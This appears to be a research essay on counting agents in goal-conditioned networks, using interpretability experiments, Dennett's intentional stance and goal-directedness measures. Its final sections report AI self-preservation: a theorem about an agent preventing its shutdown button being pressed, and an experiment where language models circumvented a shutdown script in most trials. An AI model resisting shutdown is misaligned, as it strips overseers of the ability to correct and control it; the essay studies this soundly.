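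The tasks were also very similar, differing only in which coloured object to approach, and the underwater network was not especially good at any of them. Networks might reuse less across tasks that are less similar. The earlier research on neural network modules that Liu and colleagues review had mixed results. One study found that networks mostly failed to reuse parts across tasks, while a later one found that language and vision models often broke tasks into modules.

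The policies share 97% of their weights, which is good evidence that they also share skills and knowledge, so a collection of separate policies is a poor description of these networks. It is much weaker evidence that they share a goal, so the percentage doesn't measure how close they are to being a single agent. A small difference in weights can make a large difference in aims. For example, changing one sign can turn a chess program that tries to win into one that tries to lose.

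### Where the goal is held

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the goal inside a network that moves a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. (A channel here is a grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze.) They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. In 40% of 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the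 most likely move changed in only 11%.

They could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to a high value, which often drew it to the matching part of the maze even when the cheese was elsewhere. But distant squares were harder to target, and moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese.

A small edit changed the network's destination but left its navigation skills the same. In effect, the network has an internal setting that determines where it goes. This fits both main readings, since one can count the network as a single agent that goes wherever the setting directs it, or count a new agent for each value of the setting.

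Robots that follow written instructions also seem to separate the goal from the skills. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Some of these models have one part that processes the images and instruction and another that generates the movements. In four of the five models, the researchers left the instruction blank and restored the choice of task by editing the network's activity where the instruction would have been. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not work.

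The movement part held information more specific than a task. When the researchers recorded its activity during one task and replayed it during another, the model π0.5 repeated the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Two of the other models did so in only 52% to 57%. The researchers then moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres and replayed the activity on a real robot arm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to where the object had been. Without the replay, it went to the object's new position. The network evidently uses vision to find the object, but its later stages hold a position in space, so a description such as "wants the toy in the bowl" fits the whole system better than it fits the movement part.

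It is uncertain how far such findings generalise. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared a version of π0.5 with a newer model, GR00T N1.7, and found that they differed in how strongly the instruction affected the robot and where in the network it had its effect. A common shortcut for locating these effects was reliable on GR00T but not on π0.5.

A network can also represent someone else's goal without having that goal itself. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that learned from records of goal-directed behaviour. The records had no labels for the goals, but the network still developed internal signals for the current sub-goal. A simple classifier could identify the sub-goal from these signals about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% of the time from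 the middle layers onwards. The signals describe the goals behind the recorded behaviour.

### When the scene chooses the goal

The maze network has no goal input, only a picture of the maze, so something in the picture must determine whether it heads for the cheese or the corner. Mini and colleagues tried to predict this in about 5,000 mazes from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

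In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment where the goal input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and it was often hard to explain which one they chose. Dorn et al. propose that subtle features of the environment select the goal, much as an explicit goal input would, and call this implicit goal conditioning.

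Something similar happens even when the instruction is clear. Grant and colleagues compared robots' success with the right instruction and with none, both in scenes that allowed several tasks and in scenes where the task was fairly obvious.

| Model | Several possible tasks: instruction | Several possible tasks: none | Obvious task: instruction | Obvious task: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 31.6% |
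| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 12.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0% | 0.0% | 93.0% | 70.0% |

These models relied on the instruction mainly when the scene didn't make the task obvious. The fifth, SmolVLA, was an exception on one benchmark, where it failed every time without an instruction, even when the task was obvious. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from each model's internal activity with over 99% accuracy, so the instruction had reached the network even though it had little effect on what the robot did.

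This complicates the family reading. Suppose that, with its dial at "red", the junction robot goes to the blue room whenever the hall lights are off. A defender of the family reading might count two agents at that setting, because the "red" policy has two destinations. But every policy responds to its surroundings, and we don't want a new agent for every change of lighting. A reasonable rule is that a feature switches the goal only if the robot heads for another destination when it could still reach the first. The maze network meets this test, because the mouse could reach both the cheese and the corner.

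One could still describe the mouse as a single agent that likes both places and likes cheese more when it is close. But an agent weighing reward against effort should care about the number of steps to the cheese. Straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Seeing nearby cheese seems to make the mouse pursue it, which fits a switch between goals somewhat better than a trade-off between them.

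The single-agent reading also has to change. A robot that does a task after being told not to is failing at its supposed meta-goal. Its behaviour better fits the aim of doing what the scene suggests, and following the instruction when the scene doesn't settle what to do. A single agent could still have that aim, but it would not be reliably obedient. Turning the junction robot's dial to "shutdown" while it is in the hall may therefore fail to select the shutdown policy, because the robot has almost always been on its way to a coloured room when in the hall, and being there may affect its behaviour more than the dial does.

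## Counting agents by how well goals predict behaviour

Research on a network's internals shows how much its member policies share, but doesn't settle how many agents the network amounts to. Another approach is to look at behaviour. We attribute goals to people and animals largely because this helps us predict what they will do, so perhaps the right number of agents is whatever number gives the best predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the general idea, and computer scientists have since turned it into numerical tests. These tests can rule out some bad descriptions of the junction robot, but they give the same score to describing it as one agent and describing it as several.

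### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

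Dennett also claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. By contrast, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. The difference matters little for counting agents, since on both views the test is how well the predictions turn out.

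The strategy could be too easy to satisfy if attributing beliefs and desires didn't have to help with prediction. Dennett imagines someone saying that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the attribution adds no predictive power. Abel and colleagues describe a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour and so doesn't help with prediction either.

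The same requirement rules out counting a separate agent for each day of the week, since knowing the day doesn't help predict where the junction robot will go. Splitting the robot by dial setting does help, because an observer who ignores the dial can't tell which way the robot will turn.

### Beliefs and desires as real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains in what sense beliefs and desires exist. He starts with a picture of 900 dots that form black and white bars, except that some dots are the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can send the rule for the bars and the positions of the nine exceptions, which take about ten bits each. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found it.

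Beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour, and they don't have to correspond to separate items in the head. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) repeats Dennett's example that people believe the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, and applies the idea to structure in language models.

Another of Dennett's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells could run a chess program that plays against itself. Predicting its moves cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas someone who recognised the chess game could look for White's best move. But as with the junction robot, the predictions are the same whether we count two players with opposite aims or one player who tries to win for whichever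 side is to move.

Dennett accepts that two people can describe the same thing differently without either being wrong. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on a noisy series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both can get rich, and Jones may even do better by placing more bets. Dennett thinks the same can happen when two people interpret a third person's beliefs and desires. Both interpretations might predict well for many years but differ in important cases, with no deeper fact to show which was correct, so the choice between them would be up to the observer.

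### The shortest good description of the robot

Suppose the robot works in a building with 100 rooms and has a dial with 100 settings. A list of the destinations for each setting takes about 660 bits. The rule "it goes to the room that the dial names" takes one short sentence, and it also predicts where the robot will go at settings nobody has tried. With the original three settings, the list takes only about five bits and the rule saves nothing. The case for a general rule therefore gets stronger as the number of goals grows.

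The family reading can use this rule as well as the single-agent reading can. On the family reading, for each setting there is an agent that wants the room of that name. This takes a few more words to state but makes identical predictions. The rule shortens the list of goals, which both readings need, but has no bearing on how many agents hold those goals.

A stricter test for patterns doesn't settle whether the policy is one agent or a family either. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system really has a pattern when a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. For the robot, the program has to convert the dial's position into a goal and the robot's movements into steps towards that goal. The same program works whether we describe the robot as one agent whose goal changes or as a different agent for each goal.

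The best description also depends on which behaviour it has to cover. For the robot with its dial welded at "red", mentioning the dial doesn't improve predictions, but once the observer has seen episodes with other settings, leaving it out makes them much worse.

Exceptions raise the same trade-off that Jones and Brown faced. If the robot ignores its dial whenever the hall lights are off, which happens in one episode out of ten, Jones can still do well by betting that it follows the dial. Brown will make fewer mistakes but has to check the lights. Predictions about language models seem to need many such qualifications. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that the intentional stance is often helpful for these models, but that their beliefs depend much more on context than those of people or animals. The models also tend to treat a description of a situation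 as an instruction to play a role in it.

### A test for agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Its test compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system may be a "device", which responds directly to its inputs, or an "agent", which usually takes the best action for reaching its goal. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities as the system moves.

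They tried this on a shape moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. One explanation treated the shape as a device whose move depended only on what was in front of it and on its previous move, which made it a table of 24 responses, one for each combination. The other treated the shape as an agent that wanted one of the four balloons. Both allowed for occasional departures from the table or the best route. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability of the observed moves under each explanation, so lower is better.

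| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of 6.9, as in the third row, means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent.

In another trial, the shape headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The model of an agent with a fixed goal fitted this badly, scoring 92.1 (lower is better). The device model scored 64.5, and the model of an agent that could change goals scored 30.3. This last model allows a change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so a change worsens the score without ruling out a good fit. With four goals, a change at step 20 adds about 4.4.

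Orseau and his co-authors describe this as one agent that changed its mind. However, the calculation only adds up probabilities over possible sequences of goals, so the score would still be 30.3 if two agents with fixed goals had taken turns acting. The result is good evidence that the goal changed, but it isn't evidence about how many agents there were. A model that could read a dial would do better than either description because it could anticipate each change instead of being penalised for it.

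The test also bears on the tool reading. According to Orseau and colleagues, a thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo, however, would be mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. The original junction robot is close to the thermostat, since a small table covers everything it does. A robot that can find its way around closed corridors to any of 100 rooms is closer to AlphaGo.

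The goal set on the dial predicts the robot's route better than the user's own goal does. If the user wants something from the blue room but sets the dial to "red" by mistake, the robot will go to the red room, while anyone predicting its route from the user's wish would expect it in the blue room. This counts against a defender of the tool reading who says that the goal behind the robot's route belongs to the user.

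These examples are all very simple. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the 2018 test covered only small grids, and they tried related methods in more complex environments.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how goal-directed a system is, rather than a way to sort systems into agents and devices. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimising that function.

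To use it, we need to know what behaviour to expect from a system that is optimising a given function, perhaps imperfectly. For each level of success, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most entropy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success. For a single decision d in situation s, the resulting policy is

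π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

The number β represents how reliably the system chooses the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best. (Negative values describe a system that prefers worse outcomes.) If there are n options at each decision, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_decisions ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

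The expectation is over what the system actually does, so the score is the average improvement in log probability over random guessing, at the best value of β.

In the paper's main example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

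Multiplying the utility function by a constant does not change the score, and a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and consistently avoiding cheese is no more accidental than consistently finding it.

If we don't know the utility function, we can choose target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and take the highest score among all utility functions of those variables. The result depends heavily on this choice. Any policy that does not randomise gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little. MacDermott and his co-authors also remark that a goal-conditional agent takes an instruction as part of its input, and that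 we can fully appreciate its goal-directedness only if we include the instruction among the targets, as the junction robot illustrates.

### Two rooms and a dial

Suppose the robot is in the hall and has to choose between the red room and the blue room. Its dial is set to "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, and the robot always goes to the room the dial is set to.

If the only target variable is the room, the utility function can't refer to the dial. Any such function predicts the same probability q of entering the red room at both settings. Since the robot enters each room half the time, the score is the maximum of

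½ log q + ½ log(1 − q) − log ½

The best value of q is ½, which gives a perfectly obedient robot a score of 0, the same as a robot that chooses rooms by tossing a coin.

If we add the dial to the targets, the utility function can be 1 when the room matches the dial and 0 otherwise. With a large β, this predicts every choice with near certainty, and the score rises to log 2, or about 0.69.

If the dial is at "red" 80% of the time, the room-only score becomes 0.19, the same as for the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The robot's apparent weak preference for the red room comes entirely from whoever sets the dial, and it would vanish if they chose the two settings equally often. The score that includes the dial is still 0.69.

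| What we measure | Dial evenly split | Dial at red 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole robot, utility depends on room | 0 | 0.19 |
| Whole robot, utility depends on room and dial | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Red member policy, utility depends on room | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Blue member policy, utility depends on room | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first row's low scores show that it is a bad description. The other rows don't help us choose between the single-agent and family readings, because both readings score 0.69. The single-agent score comes from the second row, and the family score is the average of the last two rows, weighted by how often each policy is active.

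Unequal performance doesn't separate the one-agent and two-agent descriptions either. Suppose the dial is evenly split between "blue" and "red", and the robot always obeys "blue" but obeys "red" only 80% of the time. Measured separately, the blue policy scores 0.69 and the red policy 0.19, an average of 0.44. A single agent that cares equally about every instruction has to use the same β at both settings, and it scores only 0.37. But a single agent might care more about obeying "blue", and as we raise the utility of a blue match relative to a red one, its score approaches 0.44. The uneven record is therefore evidence against equal concern for every instruction, but it doesn't show that there are two agents.

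The general reason is that a utility function of both the room and the dial can rank the rooms one way at "red" and any other way at "blue", so it can represent whatever goals we give the separate policies. The one-problem and many-problem descriptions are equivalent for the same reason when the dial stays fixed for an episode.

MEG also does not distinguish following the dial from seeking reward. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a decision affects a later outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the outcome. The robot's choice affects its reward only through whether the room matches the dial. The goal of matching the dial therefore predicts the choice at least as well as the goal of getting the reward, and both goals score 0.69 for an obedient robot.

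In their experiments, the goal that best predicted a policy was sometimes narrower than the goal it was optimal for. They computed the best policy for crossing a small, windy grid to reach a goal region. As the region grew from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger region is easier to reach and so reaching it gives less evidence of a goal. These scores are well above 0.69 because they add up many moves. When they searched for the utility function that best fitted the policy, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy consistently headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares described it better.

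### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

All these scores depend on the observer's choices, such as the target variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness is therefore not an objective property of a system. On their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and calling it a measurement of the system's goals reintroduces the assumption that the system has goals inside it to measure.

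Their main argument is about how finely we describe a goal. A mouse running towards a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, cheese it can eat now, or just to stop being hungry. Its route through one maze fits all of these goals. Similarly, when the robot goes to the red room with the dial at "red", its goal might be a colour, a location or whatever the dial specifies.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe situations in which behaviour gives no evidence about goals. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse that is looking for cheese moves no differently from one that is wandering. If both directions lead into the same black hole, a mouse that wants to reach it can go either way. When there is no cheese, MEG gives every possible behaviour a score of 0. This is a weaker objection, because MacDermott and his co-authors themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there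 is no goal.

The calculations also quickly become impractical when two mice can respond to each other, because each mouse's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do. This matters little for a robot with one active policy at a time, but it could be a serious problem for several copies of a language model working together.

Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. This is only weak evidence against finding goals inside networks, because the earlier experiments on maze and robot networks succeeded by editing the networks' activity while they ran, without reading the raw weights.

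Dennett had already answered a version of the main objection in *True Believers*. He wrote that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is a perfectly objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they never think of the broker as wanting to buy shares, they will miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it, namely that a different set of movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

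A follower of Dennett can say the same about the robot's scores. The observer decides whether to include the dial, but the score will then be 0.69 with it and 0 without it, whoever does the calculation. Whether a key fits a lock also depends on two things, and it isn't a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept most of this. They don't regard the measures as fundamentally misguided, and ask researchers to state their modelling assumptions and apply the methods only where those assumptions are reasonable. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about what to call "objective".

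How finely to describe a goal is a harder problem to dismiss, though experiments can help. If we swap the paint in the two rooms, a robot that seeks a colour and one that seeks a location will go to different places. MacDermott et al. suggest that changes like this might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, because only true goals would keep predicting behaviour. But there will always be some further distinction that nobody has tested. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can see everything relevant and design new environments, and if the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

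Dennett expected the problem to shrink as systems grow more complex. The mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature. If we give the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations will fit, though they may never narrow to one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which develops a mathematical version of the stance, holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. It also questions whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle.

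### When the number of agents affects the prediction

MEG can also be applied to the earlier question of whether the robot, with its dial at "red", would avoid blocking the door to the blue room. Suppose two equally good routes lead to the red room, but on one of them the robot has to push a crate in front of the blue door, where it will still be in the way during the next episode.

If the target variables cover only the current episode, both routes have the same utility and the choice between them scores 0. If we add the next episode's result to the targets, and 95% of the time the robot takes the route that keeps the door clear, the choice scores 0.49. That would be a reason to attribute an aim that extends beyond the current instruction. Ordinary training rewards only the current episode, so it gives us little reason to expect this behaviour. A robot might also avoid crates out of habit,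 so a careful experimenter would check whether it still avoids them when they can't block anything.

A positive result would still be compatible with counting several agents. A defender of the family reading could say that the red agent cares about the blue agent's success, which would predict the same choice of route. The experiment would show how far the robot's concerns extend, and that matters for the argument about power-seeking however many agents we count. If two descriptions agree on every such choice, the intentional stance gives no further reason to prefer one, and we can use whichever is more convenient. An engineer who wants to know why the robot keeps failing at "blue" may find it easier to think about the blue policy alone, while a customer deciding whether to buy the robot will probably think of it as one machine that follows instructions.

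## Whether the network has a goal when no instruction is active

Suppose the junction robot's dial has a fourth position, and the robot is waiting at the junction with the dial set to that position, "off". Behavioural tests for goals can reveal little here, because the robot isn't doing anything. But people keep most of their goals while doing nothing about them. Someone who is asleep still wants to pay off the mortgage. If the robot has the meta-goal of satisfying its instructions, it presumably has that goal before an instruction arrives, whereas if it is a tool, it has no goal while it waits.

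A robot's network may keep running with the dial at "off", so we can watch what it does. A language model does no computation between requests, when its weights are just in storage, whereas a sleeping person's brain is still active. If the stored model has any goals, they must consist in facts about what it would do if it were run.

### Active and inactive desires

A desire is occurrent while it is playing some part in a person's mind, and standing when the person has it but it isn't playing any part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates occurrent desire with Nora, who wants tea now and keeps thinking about it, and standing desire with Ben, who for two or three months wants a new pair of skates but seldom thinks about them. A person can have an occurrent desire without acting on it, as when someone makes breakfast while longing to be back in bed.

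Some philosophers say that occurrent states are conscious ones. On that view, we would have to settle whether the robot is conscious before we could tell whether it has an occurrent goal. Gary Bartlett (2017), in *Occurrent States*, argues that they are active states instead, and Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, uses the same definition for beliefs. For example, a belief that all spiders are dangerous can affect what someone does without ever entering their consciousness. By this standard, the robot has an occurrent goal whenever some state of its network is steering it towards the red room. The experiments that redirected maze and robot networks by editing their activity found states of roughly this kind.

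Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a "standing desire" is just a disposition to generate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that standing desires help explain what happens in people's minds. For example, a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen catches Nora's attention because she wants to know what tea is available, and it delights her because she wants to try new kinds. It seems natural to call whatever produces these effects a desire.

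Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that dispositions are all there is to any desire, occurrent or standing. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) proposed this kind of account for attitudes in general, and *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) applies it to desire. To want one's daughter to do well at school is to be disposed to encourage her, feel good when she succeeds, make plans that help her, and so on. Nothing more has to be true of the brain. Wanting a beer now and wanting the fridge stocked with beer differ only in how long the dispositions last. A person needs to match the pattern of dispositions only closely enough, so there are in-between cases, such as a dieter looking at a cake, in which neither "wants it" nor "doesn't want it" is quite right.

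If a desire has to be a stored item, we should search the network's weights for one. If Schwitzgebel is right, we should instead ask which dispositions the idle robot has, and its internal structure matters only because it produces them. But his pattern of dispositions includes feelings as well as actions and plans, so a robot without feelings would match only part of it.

### Having a goal or being ready to acquire one

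Even if desires are dispositions, not every disposition connected with a goal amounts to having that goal. Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) draws the relevant distinction for beliefs, between having a belief without thinking about it and merely being disposed to form it when the question comes up. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) gives the example that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. Most people have never considered this but would agree at once if asked. Some would call this a tacit belief, but in Audi's terms it is a disposition to believe.

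Physical dispositions show the same difference. A glass packed in foam is fragile, even though the foam keeps it from breaking. Water isn't brittle, although it would become brittle if it froze. A standing goal is like the glass's fragility, present but kept from having its usual effects. A system merely disposed to acquire a goal is like the water.

We can use the most widely held theory of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls action-based, to tell which of these describes the idle robot. In its more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. For example, Janet wants a mango but can't face going shopping. She still has the desire because she would get a mango if it were more convenient. Suppose we make things convenient for the robot, with a full battery and every door open. If it still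 stays at the junction with its dial at "off", it probably has no standing desire for the red room. Turning the dial to "red" would make it go, but this changes the robot's dispositions, much as freezing changes water's, rather than removing an obstacle to an existing goal.

"Off" might suppress goals that the robot still has. We could check this by leaving the instruction blank instead of replacing it with "off". When Grant and colleagues left it blank, most of their robot models still often did a task that the scene made obvious. But this doesn't show that they had the goal all along, because the scene may have produced it, just as an instruction would.

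Frise describes an argument from simplicity for thinking that beliefs persist while inactive. Someone puts a phone in a pocket and reaches for it when it rings an hour later. It is simpler to suppose that the belief about the phone's location lasted for the hour than that it disappeared and formed again. The argument is weaker for a robot that goes to the red room on Monday and again on Tuesday, because the dial brings the goal back. The robot would have gone to the blue room just as readily if someone had turned the dial to "blue".

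However, Frise doubts that people have stored beliefs in the sense of stored representations. Psychologists have found that memory discards most of the information that enters it, changes what remains, and rebuilds it during recall, partly from the surrounding context. For instance, a leading question can add details to what a witness remembers. Frise says memory is more like a factory than a storehouse. He concludes that people don't have stored beliefs if a belief requires a stored representation, but do if beliefs are sets of dispositions. He doesn't choose between these two views of belief.

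If he is right about memory, it would be unfair to deny that the network has standing goals just because its weights don't contain a list of them. The stronger reason to deny it is that the idle robot doesn't pursue any goal even when it easily could.

### Four things the idle robot might have

The robot might have a standing desire to reach each of its destinations. This fits a version of the family reading in which all the agents exist at once and the dial holds back all but one. Each desire should then have some effect even when the dial hasn't selected it. With the dial at "off", the robot might wander into the red room if the door were open. With the dial at "blue", it might slow down as it passed the red door. Training doesn't reward slowing down, because any delay on the way to the blue room lowers the robot's return.

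Or it might have a standing desire that its instruction be satisfied, which is the meta-goal of the single-agent reading. A robot with this desire should do things that help with instructions in general, even before it knows the next one. Suppose there is a charging point beside the junction, and a full battery raises the robot's chance of reaching either coloured room from 0.6 to 0.9. If the robot can work this out, it has a reason to charge while it waits.

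The network might instead have conditional desires, such as a desire to reach the red room if told "red". The encyclopedia mentions the desire to have a beer later if one is not too tired. If the person turns out to be too tired, the desire seems to lapse rather than go unsatisfied. Still, someone with this desire has a reason to buy beer on the way home, and a robot with conditional desires likewise has a reason to charge its battery. These desires could belong to a single agent with no overall aim, or each could belong to a different member of a family.

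Finally, the robot might have only a disposition to acquire a desire when someone turns the dial. A non-smoker who would crave cigarettes after taking up smoking has no reason to buy an ashtray now, and the robot likewise has no reason to charge its battery until then. This possibility fits both the tool reading and a version of the family reading in which each agent exists only while its goal is active.

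| What the idle robot has | Readings it fits | What a capable robot would do at "off" |
|---|---|---|
| A standing desire for each destination | Family, with all members present | Take easy chances to reach them |
| A standing desire that its instruction be satisfied | Single agent with a meta-goal | Prepare for instructions |
| Conditional desires | Single agent without a meta-goal, or family | Prepare for instructions |
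| A disposition to acquire desires | Tool, or family whose members come and go | Nothing in particular |

In the training described earlier, every episode began with a goal already set and ended when the robot reached it, so the robot got no practice at waiting and no reward for preparing. A network trained this way seems most likely to have a disposition to acquire desires. If the designers had instead rewarded the robot for its success over a whole day of errands, charging between them would have raised its score. But the robot might charge out of habit, so to conclude that it had a goal between errands, we would need to see it make preparations it hadn't learned in training.

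Schwitzgebel's account also raises a problem for counting a separate agent for each goal. He argues that there is no fact about how many desires a person has, because a person's dispositions fit many overlapping descriptions. The junction robot's three goals are easy to count, but a robot that follows written instructions might be able to fetch a cup, a blue cup, or the blue cup nearest the window. If each goal needs its own agent, there may be no definite number of agents either. Counting instructions instead would turn two wordings of the same request into two agents.

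### How an instruction changes preferences

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains conditional preference with a story about his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat it, but given that the dog has been told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it.

Thorstad uses the distinction to respond to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley's agent has a shutdown button, which it can press, leave alone, or prevent anyone from pressing. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects to prefer the results of staying on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button. Thorstad points out that nobody has asked this agent to shut down, and he gives two reasons why a request could change its choice.

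A request carries information. If people ask an agent to stop, it should think it more likely that continuing would turn out badly, so it may choose to stop even though its ultimate aims are the same. The agent may also care about the request itself. It may prefer to carry on if nobody has asked it to stop, but prefer to stop if somebody has. Such preferences violate Thornley's assumption that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button.

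Either possibility could hold for the junction robot. If it treats the dial as information, it could have a single standing desire that its user get what they need. It would go to the blue room if it could tell that the user had set the dial to "red" by mistake. A robot whose meta-goal is to satisfy the instruction would still go to the red room.

If the robot cares about the instruction itself, it has preferences over combinations of an instruction and a room. The simplest version gives a value of 1 to every match and 0 to every mismatch. Now suppose we add 5 to both values for the instruction "blue":

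| Instruction | Enters red room | Enters blue room |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 1 | 0 |
| "Blue" | 5 | 6 |

A robot with these values has the same conditional preferences as before, and still goes to the red room when told "red" and the blue room when told "blue". But it would rather be told "blue" and fail (worth 5) than be told "red" and succeed (worth 1). This robot doesn't simply want its instruction to be satisfied, so the meta-goal involves more than a set of conditional preferences.

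Training can't reveal this difference if the designers set the dial before each episode. Suppose we add a constant c_g to the return of every episode with goal g. The average that training tries to raise becomes

J′(π) = J(π) + Σ_g p(g) · c_g

The last term is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. A robot with the meta-goal and a robot that strongly prefers blue instructions would therefore behave identically in training. They could behave differently only if they had some influence over which instruction they received.

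Experiments with language models show how much an instruction can change an apparent preference. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

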